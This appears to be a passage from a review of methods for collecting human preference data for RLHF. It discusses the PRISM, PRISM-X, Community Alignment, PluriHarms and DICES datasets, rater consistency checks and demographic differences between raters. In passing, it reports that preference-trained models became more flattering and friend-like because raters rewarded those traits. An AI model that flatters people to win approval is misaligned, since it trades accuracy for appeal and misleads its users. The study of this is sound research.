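1. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four of 21 models replied. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words, so that length would influence the ratings less.
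2. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software saved the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.
3. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies at each later turn.
4. At the end, the participant rated the winning model on several qualities, rated how much each quality had mattered to the choice, and wrote a comment. Comments averaged 29 words.

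PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, each with a code linking it to the participant's survey answers. Participants took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so wages came to roughly £15,750, or 23p per scored reply. Platform fees, model costs and the researchers' time would add to that.

Kirk and colleagues collected ratings instead of simple choices because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. People use scales differently, though, so comparing one person's ratings with each other is safer than comparing raw scores between people. Kirk and colleagues also accept that rating takes more effort than choosing and adds some noise.

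### How the choice of participants changes the winner

A model can rank low with one group because that group dislikes its replies, or because the group asks about subjects the model handles badly. PRISM's prompts varied with who wrote them. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between personal traits and topics were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel than younger people did.

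Preferences also varied from person to person among the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked some version of "Does God exist?" The researchers could see this only because the record includes both the prompt and each participant's religion.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with a method related to the one Google originally used to rank web pages. In this method, a hypothetical person moves from model to model, and is more likely to move to a model the more often it beat the current one. Models are ranked by the share of time this person spends at each in the long run. The researchers applied the method to 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants and counted scores within five points of each other as ties.

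Across repeated random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models' scores were so noisy that no clear winner emerged. The rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since samples of 100 were already unstable. Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

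A further experiment simulated a developer's choice between models. The researchers selected the model that a panel of participants rated highest, then measured how well it suited other people. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample. Others were made up of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a poor model. In the US data, all-male panels chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. All-white panels chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the representative panels' choices but suited non-white people worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

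No model suited everyone. An American participant shown the most popular model and three others drawn at random had a 45% chance of choosing it, compared with 25% for a random pick. The rankings are now of historical interest because all the models date from 2023. Panel size and membership will probably still affect results for newer models, though the size of the effect may differ when the models are closer in quality.

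### Ten people on the same replies

In PRISM, almost every prompt comes from only one person, so differences between people are mixed up with differences between prompts. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released after their study of values, deals with this by having at least ten people judge each of 2,582 sets of replies.

| | Anthropic's early data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
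|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | Once per conversation | On 44% of comparisons |

Community Alignment has 8.6 times as many comparisons as PRISM but only 2.4 times as many people. The extra choices per person help researchers learn an individual's tastes, but they add less to an estimate of what a population wants because one person's choices tend to be correlated, which the design effect accounts for.

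Ten raters give only a rough estimate of what the population prefers in any one set of replies. If 64% of the population prefers a reply, the share in a random group of ten has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/10), or about 15 percentage points. Overlapping ratings become useful when researchers pool many sets, because they can then study which kinds of prompt divide people most, or test whether results tend to be close when a reward model predicts they will be.

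The raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They judged some prompts that the researchers had prepared and wrote others themselves. The instructions told them to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Under the scheme set out earlier, answers given this way are evidence about a community's views, so it matters who the raters were.

The team wanted samples that resembled each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian raters were men, and people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help over live video calls. The researchers then recruited more people from underrepresented groups and used an algorithm to select 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the targets. They could not balance education, and they warn against treating this subset as fully representative. They needed a record of each rater's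 background to build the subset and report the gaps.

Each written explanation applies to a single choice. One rater preferred a reply for "its measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. PRISM's comments concern a whole conversation, so they are harder to connect to a particular choice. A reason for each choice lets a developer distinguish a rater who picked a reply for its tone from one who picked the same reply for its facts.

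Raters had to explain every choice during training, while in the main phase the researchers requested explanations for 28% of choices. The released data has explanations for 44% of choices, which would make sense if it includes the training answers. If so, the explanations come disproportionately from raters' first few conversations, when they were fresh and knew auditors were checking their work.

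### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, from June 2026, examines the instructions that all 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI in PRISM's opening survey. One researcher read every answer and marked which values from a fixed list the person wanted or opposed. A second researcher independently coded a 10% sample, and a language model coded all the answers.

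Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. A few wanted it to report unpopular views even if they caused offence.

Other values divided people. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. About 11% mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the model will discuss. Of those, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Many people also attached conditions, such as allowing rude language only when the user asks for it. A preference comparison can't record such a condition unless the prompt happens to test it.

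These percentages depend on who did the coding. The two researchers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49), and the main coder had seen the language model's results before finishing. The question format matters even more. The 49% is the share of people who thought to mention truth in open answers that averaged 40 words. When asked directly in the same survey, participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Developers can therefore use the open answers to find ideas they hadn't considered, but the answers are a poor measure of how many people hold those ideas.

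PRISM links instructions to conversations, so the researchers could also look at what people did. In a random sample of 50 conversations, 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but it shows that people who want the truth can still reward a false reply if they don't notice the error. In another case, a participant regarded accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. A developer who saw only that person's ratings could easily have mistaken a disagreement about facts for a preference about style.

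### Testing personalised models on the people who trained them

Rater identifiers also allow a developer to train a model for a particular person. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with PRISM and then invited the participants back in September 2025 to judge the results. In all, 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each one evaluated four models without knowing which was which:

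- a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- a pooled model, which the researchers made by training the base model with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences;
- a personalised model, which also learned ten numerical "soft tokens" for each participant and received them ahead of every prompt;
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or on a summary that also covered their past preferences.

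The personalised model's training extends DPO. Take one recorded choice by user u. Let D(u) be the difference in DPO's implied reward between the preferred and rejected replies when the model receives that user's tokens, and D(0) the difference when it receives generic tokens. Training minimises the average of

−[α · log σ(D(u)) + (1 − α) · log σ(D(0))]

The first part trains the model to fit each choice using information about who made it, and the second trains it to fit the choice without that information. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The generic tokens capture what users have in common, and the model can use them for a new user.

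Each participant completed four rounds, three on the original PRISM topic types and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote a prompt, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked the best. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

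| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Later rating, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points to the rating, and the final rankings showed no significant difference between the personalised and pooled models. The poor result for prompting may not apply to commercial chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts.

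Part of the improvement came from longer replies. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of selection by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage. An automated grader also rated the trained models as more flattering and more likely to act as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, so knowing who made each choice did not prevent the trained models from developing them.

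The researchers also showed participants the instructions they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because it is easy to agree with one's own words when they are on the screen. Almost half of the participants edited the text. The researchers describe the edits as small, but the average change was 121 characters, which is a lot for an answer of about 40 words. Only about a third of the original participants returned, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

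### Simulated users and the value of recording order

Researchers often test personalised models on simulated users, since paying people is slow and expensive. PRISM-X checked this approach by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, instructions and description of their values. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read transcripts of their real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models. Guessing would give 25%. As an upper benchmark, the researchers measured how often a participant's ratings and ranking in the same round named the same favourite, which was 68.8% of the time.

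The simulated users did much better on average preferences. Their overall scores for the models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or higher, although a correlation across only four models is weak evidence of accuracy. The version given human transcripts also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the reverse of the human ranking.

The researchers randomised and recorded the order of the models, which revealed a serious order bias in GPT-4o's rankings that could otherwise have been mistaken for a real preference. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. People ranked the first model best 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6% of the time.

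The simulated users also raised different topics. They favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income and, unlike real participants, rarely raised abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation method is fairly simple and that better ones now exist, so these results do not show the limit of what simulation can achieve.

### How far to trust a written reason

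The reason a person writes down for a choice may differ from what caused it. Someone drawn to the longer of two replies might sincerely write that it was more thorough. PRISM offers slight evidence of this. When participants said that a model had performed well on some quality, they usually also said that the quality had mattered to their choice, except for safety. Both sets of ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and neither closely matched what the same people had called important beforehand. People who like a reply and then rate it highly on every quality would produce this pattern, although Kirk and colleagues point out that the topics, models or task design could also explain it.

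Quality checks can make the problem worse. Community Alignment's auditors graded explanations as high, medium or low quality, and the team removed raters who repeatedly gave poor ones. This discourages careless work, but it also encourages raters who had a simple reason, or none, to invent a detailed one.

A developer can ask a random half of raters for their reasons and check whether they choose differently from the rest, since having to justify a choice may change it. The developer can also check whether raters' reasons predict their later choices. A rater who praises measured advice, for example, should tend to pick measured replies on other prompts. Until reasons pass such tests, it is safer to use them to find misunderstandings and missing options than to train on them directly.

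### Language, privacy and cost

PRISM's data is less varied than its coverage of 75 countries suggests. The researchers recruited only people fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people. Community Alignment covers five languages, but its instructions were in English and raters had to write their reasons in English so that auditors could read them. A Hindi speaker with no English could not take part, and one with basic English might give a simpler reason than the one they had in mind. It would be better to collect reasons in the rater's own language and publish a translation alongside.

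Detailed records also make it easier to identify people. If a file lists six age bands, two genders, five levels of education, four marital statuses and five kinds of employment, there are 1,200 possible combinations. In a national sample of 300, many participants would be the only person with theirs. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part could then find that person's conversations about religion or abortion. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they accept that some risk remains.

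Merging small categories makes participants harder to identify, but it can also hide the minorities whose views the record should preserve. A compromise is to publish broad categories and give vetted researchers access to the detailed ones. The information needed to contact participants again, which PRISM-X relied on, should stay with the original team.

Reasons are probably the most expensive field to collect. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each reason takes one minute to write, the dataset's roughly 103,000 reasons would have cost between $48,000 and $154,000 in wages, before any auditing. A developer with less money could ask for reasons on a random tenth of choices and record the other fields for all of them.

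### What a data release should publish

- The target population, how the developer recruited raters, and how many people it invited, accepted and removed.
- One row per answer, with a coded rater identifier, the prompt, every candidate, the model behind each one and its position on the screen.
- The answer itself, including ties and "I can't judge", with its strength and the time it took.
- The full instructions, questions and screenshots for each version of the task, with the dates of use.
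- Raters' backgrounds in categories broad enough to protect them, and the rules for any balanced subset.
- Written reasons in the original language, with an account of when raters had to give them and how auditors judged them.
- Rates of pay, the terms of consent, the privacy checks, and how researchers can apply to see restricted fields.

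## Checking whether answers reflect stable preferences

A record of which reply a rater chose doesn't show whether the rater would choose it again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check this before deciding how to combine people's answers. For instance, a company that trains a personalised model on someone's choices assumes that the person has preferences stable enough to learn.

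### Answers that people would not repeat

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, an idea that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that for many people, on many policy issues, answers to the same question at different times had a correlation close to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues, who summarise his work, explain that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. PRISM contains a possible chatbot example, in which a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored this same reply 10, 50 and 100.

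In other cases people have relevant views but must form a preference from them while answering, using whatever comes to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described these constructed preferences in 1995. In an experiment on framing, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Another PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model declined to take a side. The participant gave this reply scores of 87 and 54. The score may have depended on whether the reply first struck the participant as balanced or evasive.

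People can also have firm preferences and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in every group that answers it. "Which reply is more helpful?" lacks this property if some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. For example, one reply to a user who has just lost a job might explain how to claim benefits, while another offers sympathy. Two raters could agree about what the user needs and still pick different replies as the more "helpful". A developer who mistakes this for a clash of values might build personalised models when rewriting the question would have been enough.

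### Matching the check to the problem

| Check | What the developer does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Shows the same prompt and replies again later | The rater may have no opinion |
| Reworded items | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | The wording shaped the preference |
| Reversed order | Swaps the positions of the replies | The rater favours one position or is taking a shortcut |
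| Related items | Asks about several cases that involve the same value | The rater has no settled position on that value |
| Interviews | Asks raters what the question meant to them | Raters are judging different constructs |

Repeating an item can fail to detect a constructed preference. If a phrase in the item always brings the same thought to mind, the rater will keep giving the same answer. Only a reworded version would show that the answer depended on the phrase.

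Consistency checks can all miss a failure of measurement invariance, in which raters understand the same question differently. A rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" will choose the sympathetic reply when the comparison is repeated, when the replies swap sides of the screen, and when the user has lost a pet instead of a job, so the rater's answers will look perfectly consistent. To find the misunderstanding, the developer has to ask the rater about it or compare groups of raters to see whether one question shows a different pattern of answers from the rest.

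Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which allows only a rough judgment. If a rater's true agreement rate is 85%, the rate measured over 20 repeats has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/20), or about eight percentage points. A developer could use that many repeats to spot someone who clicks at random, but not to rank careful raters. The 100 repeats per person in the cost example would cut the error to under four points.

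Reworded items are harder to produce because the meaning must stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a pair, since the second adds a requirement. But they accept a pair asking how "harmful" and how "dangerous" a prompt is, even though a request to spread an embarrassing rumour could be harmful without being dangerous. They also estimate that an expert could write 1,000 pairs in two to four hours, which allows 7 to 14 seconds per pair and is surely too little.

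One recommendation for the most important datasets is to have the same people repeat 20–30% of the items after a week or two, and to interview 10 to 20 of those people. This would roughly double the cost of collecting the data.

### What 85% agreement means

Suppose that 30% of the answers to a two-way choice are coin flips and the rest never change. When raters see the same choice again, the stable answers always match and the coin flips match half the time, so

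repeat agreement = 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%

That sounds high, but pure coin-flipping would give 50%. Suppose also that 80% of the stable answers favour reply A. The developer then observes

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90.

The language model then learns less from the comparison. Under the penalised objective described earlier, with τ = 1, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^1.39 = 4.0 in the first case and by e^0.90 = 2.4 in the second. The developer could compensate by lowering τ if coin flips were equally common on every topic, but they probably aren't. If raters guess more often about medicine than about jokes, the reward model will penalise a bad medical answer less than a bad joke, even when informed people would consider the medical answer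 worse.

The developer can use the repeats to undo the shrinkage. The share of coin flips is 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 30%, and the share of stable answers favouring A is (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 80%. This correction depends on every answer being either fixed or random. If every rater instead leans towards one reply and picks it about 92% of the time, repeat agreement is also 85%, but an observed 71% for A means that 75% of raters lean towards A. Showing some items three or four times would help distinguish the two cases.

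Asking raters the same question twice can also show whether the 64% result from earlier reflects an indifferent public or a divided one. Indifferent raters' two answers will match 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time, while the answers of raters with firm preferences will always match.

### How inconsistent PRISM's participants were

PRISM was not designed to include repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental ones. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They kept pairs from the same participant with a similarity of at least 0.9 and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 points because it was larger than one standard deviation of the usual shifts in a person's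 scores.

By this test, 136 pairs were inconsistent, or 19.9% of the total. But the search matched only the prompts, so the replies could differ. The replies were identical in 65 of the 136 pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. In more than half of the inconsistent pairs, the participant gave different scores to different replies, which may have been reasonable.

The appendix also gives a median per-participant inconsistency rate of 56.4%. This differs from the 19.9% rate mainly because it is based on a different set of pairs, 43,933 rather than about 683, at the same similarity threshold. Using a median explains little of the difference, since the pooled rate in the larger set is 54.9%.

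PRISM's design may explain the larger set's high rate. Participants rated up to four replies to each opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs of replies to exactly the same prompt. The 8,011 conversations contain more than 40,000 such pairs, close to the size of the larger set. If most of the set's pairs came from these opening prompts, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people gave different scores to different replies, which would suggest that they had preferences.

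The 44 fully identical cases are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the participant's message. They judged the remaining case to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

Non-attitudes made up 25 of the 44 PRISM cases analyzed (57%), but this percentage can't be applied to all of PRISM's ratings. The analysis included only cases where scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points, and left out participants who scored a repeated reply consistently. The 25 non-attitudes would be 25% of all identical repeats if there were 100 in total, but only 1% if there were 2,500. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

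Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the opening turn, participants rated two replies sampled from one model. Two such samples can be identical. In one case, the message was "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person," which a participant is unlikely to have typed twice. They may have seen two identical replies side by side and scored them 63 and 85 because they assumed there had to be a difference. That would still be a measurement problem, but it would give little evidence about whether the person's views were stable.

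### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 messages to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody rated the same message twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of similar messages, which gave 673 pairs of scores.

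Scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases, and 91 of the 100 raters had at least one such gap. A share of raters this high is expected given the overall rate. If each rater had an independent 35.7% chance of a gap on each of seven pairs, about 95% of them would have at least one.

Many of these gaps were also correct, because one message was clearly worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one pair, for example, one message asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis with stricter definitions. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of scores differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 7.9% of raters' scores put the milder message more than 15 points above the worse one. Together, these scores make up 11.6% of the 673 cases, a more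 believable figure.

In the most dramatic case, one rater scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a constructed preference, in which the rater reacted to the technical wording. But the rater may have forgotten an instruction to imagine that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. Someone who assumed instead that the assistant would refuse the second request could sensibly have scored it 0. A short interview might have shown which explanation was right.

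It is also doubtful that the pairs were equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, rising in steps from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any one prompt. Two similar messages may therefore be versions of the same prompt that the model wrote to differ in harm. Raters as a group scored the two reactor requests differently, at 79.6 and 64.7 on average.

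Another supposedly equivalent pair asks how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but only one version adds "without exploiting them". In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference. One researcher made all these judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen them. Even so, some of the variation in raters' scores is probably real instability, since the two app questions had almost equal averages, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

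The researchers also ran their own survey of 15 people, two of whom shifted by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings.

Other results from PluriHarms suggest that people's judgments are partly stable. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 messages and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If people differed only through random error, their own ratings would not have led to better predictions. Some of the improvement may come from stable habits in using the scale, such as avoiding high numbers.

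### Whether strict raters only look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They had three language models sort the messages into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then computed, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

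A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to messages on the same theme. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than other raters, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

The ratio may be measuring something other than consistency. Suppose five messages about drugs range from a question about side effects to a request for help with selling them. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another objects to the whole subject and scores each one 90. The second rater has no variance within the theme and so looks perfectly consistent, while the first looks less consistent because they distinguished between the messages. The second rater's average is also 40 points higher. A few raters like the second could produce a negative correlation even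 if no one is inconsistent.

The 100-point maximum can also distort the ratio. Using a narrow range of scores does not lower the ratio by itself, because halving every score shrinks both variances by the same factor. Suppose a rater gives five mild messages 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five dangerous ones 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The ratio is 0.27 for each theme. A stricter rater sees the same differences but scores every message 30 points higher, up to the maximum, so the dangerous messages get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. That rater's ratio is 0.12 for the dangerous theme and 0.37 for the mild one. Strict raters therefore look more consistent on dangerous themes and less consistent on mild ones, and the overall effect depends on the mix of themes.

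These doubts matter for the paper's most practical claim, that filtering out raters with high ratios changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a message as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of low-ratio raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of high-ratio raters did so on 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two, 18.7%, is close to the published figure, so the effect of filtering was probably nearer 11%.

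Some verdicts would have changed however the raters were split. If half of all raters score a message above 50, two random panels of five will disagree about it half the time. A fair test would compare these results with panels drawn from random halves of the raters. Until someone does this, a developer who filters by the ratio risks removing people who judge each message on its merits and keeping those who condemn whole topics. The resulting model would refuse more often, and the developer might wrongly attribute the change to better data.

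### Noise, cost and the missing test

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these checks are needed even though reward models already allow for noise. They say the usual models assume random mistakes that cancel out, while the errors they describe are systematic and follow the wording or design of the task. They would welcome noise models that represent such errors. Even random errors don't cancel completely, as the fall from 1.39 to 0.90 shows.

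They accept that a full set of checks is expensive, and suggest repeating 5% of items for partial information at a modest cost. They also take seriously the objection that models trained with RLHF already work well. Their possible explanations are that the errors are harmless in ordinary use, or that the evaluations contain the same errors as the training data.

They say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting answers by these checks improves a reward model. A developer could test this by training one reward model on all the answers, another with less weight on inconsistent raters, and a third after removing the same amount of data at random. The developer could then compare how well each model predicts choices that raters made the same way twice.

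### Attention checks, response times and AI-written answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people gave inconsistent answers because they weren't paying attention. Everyone left in PluriHarms had passed its attention checks, and as a group they gave obviously harmful messages an average score of 92 and obviously harmless ones an average of 7. The researchers add that in PRISM, the inconsistent scores for greetings were all non-attitudes, while those on contested subjects were mostly constructed preferences. That pattern is weak evidence, because they classified a case as a non-attitude partly on the grounds that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content.

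The attention checks could also have missed raters who occasionally stopped reading. Li and colleagues placed three checks among the messages, each telling raters to choose a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them. Someone who stops reading on one message in ten and picks a random score has about a 78% chance of passing all three checks, and someone who does this on three messages in ten has a 44% chance. The checks are good at catching people who never read anything, but occasional lapses could still explain a few wild scores among 150.

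Response times can reveal some of these lapses. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than a minute and a half to read two 200-word replies, so a choice made after ten seconds should be checked. But ten seconds would be enough to reject the two-word reply "Jacob Zuma", so developers should compare response times with the length and difficulty of each item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast work and paying people in a way that doesn't penalize careful work.

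AI tools make all these checks harder to interpret. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from submitting answers written by a language model, but this relied on the participants' cooperation. A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot may well pass an attention check, since the chatbot can read the instruction to choose a score between 40 and 60. The rater could also wait before submitting the answer.

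A rater who has a language model do the work might look unusually consistent, since Reiter and colleagues found that language models mostly repeat their own labels when the task design stays the same. A developer who gave more weight to consistent raters could therefore end up favouring those who used a model.

Reversing the order of the replies may reveal more, because GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first when it simulated the participants in PRISM-X. Newer models may not share this bias, so a developer would need to test current ones before relying on this check. The developer could also ask raters to discuss a few of their recent choices in a short call. Before accusing anyone, the developer should find out what they used a chatbot for, since a rater who decides alone and uses one to translate the reason into English has still supplied a human preference.

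## Measuring and adjusting for differences between groups of raters

Raters who are each consistent in their own answers can still disagree with each other. If their answers vary with traits such as age, race or education, a pool with the wrong mix of people gives the wrong average. A developer who has recorded raters' backgrounds can try to correct this afterwards. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how strongly background affects answers, and studies of this seem to contradict each other.

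### Evidence that groups judge differently

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduce a public collection of safety ratings with far more raters per item than usual. They took conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot and asked raters whether its last reply was safe. For 350 of the conversations, they recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by age group and race, and had each rater judge all 350. They kept 104 raters after removing those who worked suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout. They counted a rater as judging a reply unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

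With this many raters, researchers can compare groups on a single conversation. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

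They then analysed the whole dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Their statistical model predicts each rating from the rater's traits, allowing for how strict that rater is in general and how bad the conversation is. Race alone made no clear difference and gender alone probably made a small one, but combinations of the two mattered more. By the model's estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give a rating other than "safe".

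Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age. The groups are also small. Only 10 raters were Indigenous, for example, so any estimate for Indigenous women is based on very few people.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Its POPQUORN dataset has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. After adjustment for differences between comments, Black raters gave scores 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and White raters gave scores 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores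 hardly differed. In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails. Black raters scored them 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did, and people with a college degree scored them 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school.

The standard errors understate the uncertainty in these estimates, because each person rated about 50 texts and the analysis treats those ratings as independent once the text is accounted for. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the standard errors should be √5.9 = 2.4 times as large. The difference in offensiveness scores between Black and Asian raters would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The differences in politeness scores by race and education would still exceed the threshold, at 2.5 and 4.0 standard errors.

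Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters with the people who had originally scored the Reddit comments. White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original annotators were mostly White, but the gap is weak evidence for this because the groups differed in size. Each comment had about nine raters, and in a sample that matches the US population perhaps six would be White and one Black. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it correlates more strongly with the original scores. Given how much these raters agreed overall, using one rating instead of six would by itself cut a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

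### Evidence that background adds little

Other studies train models to predict each rater's judgments and test whether demographic information improves the predictions. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model has a shared part that processes the comment and a small separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also trained models after randomly shuffling people between the groups.

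The group components made no significant difference. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many of a label's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it applies the label. For women, the score was 62.2 without group components, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

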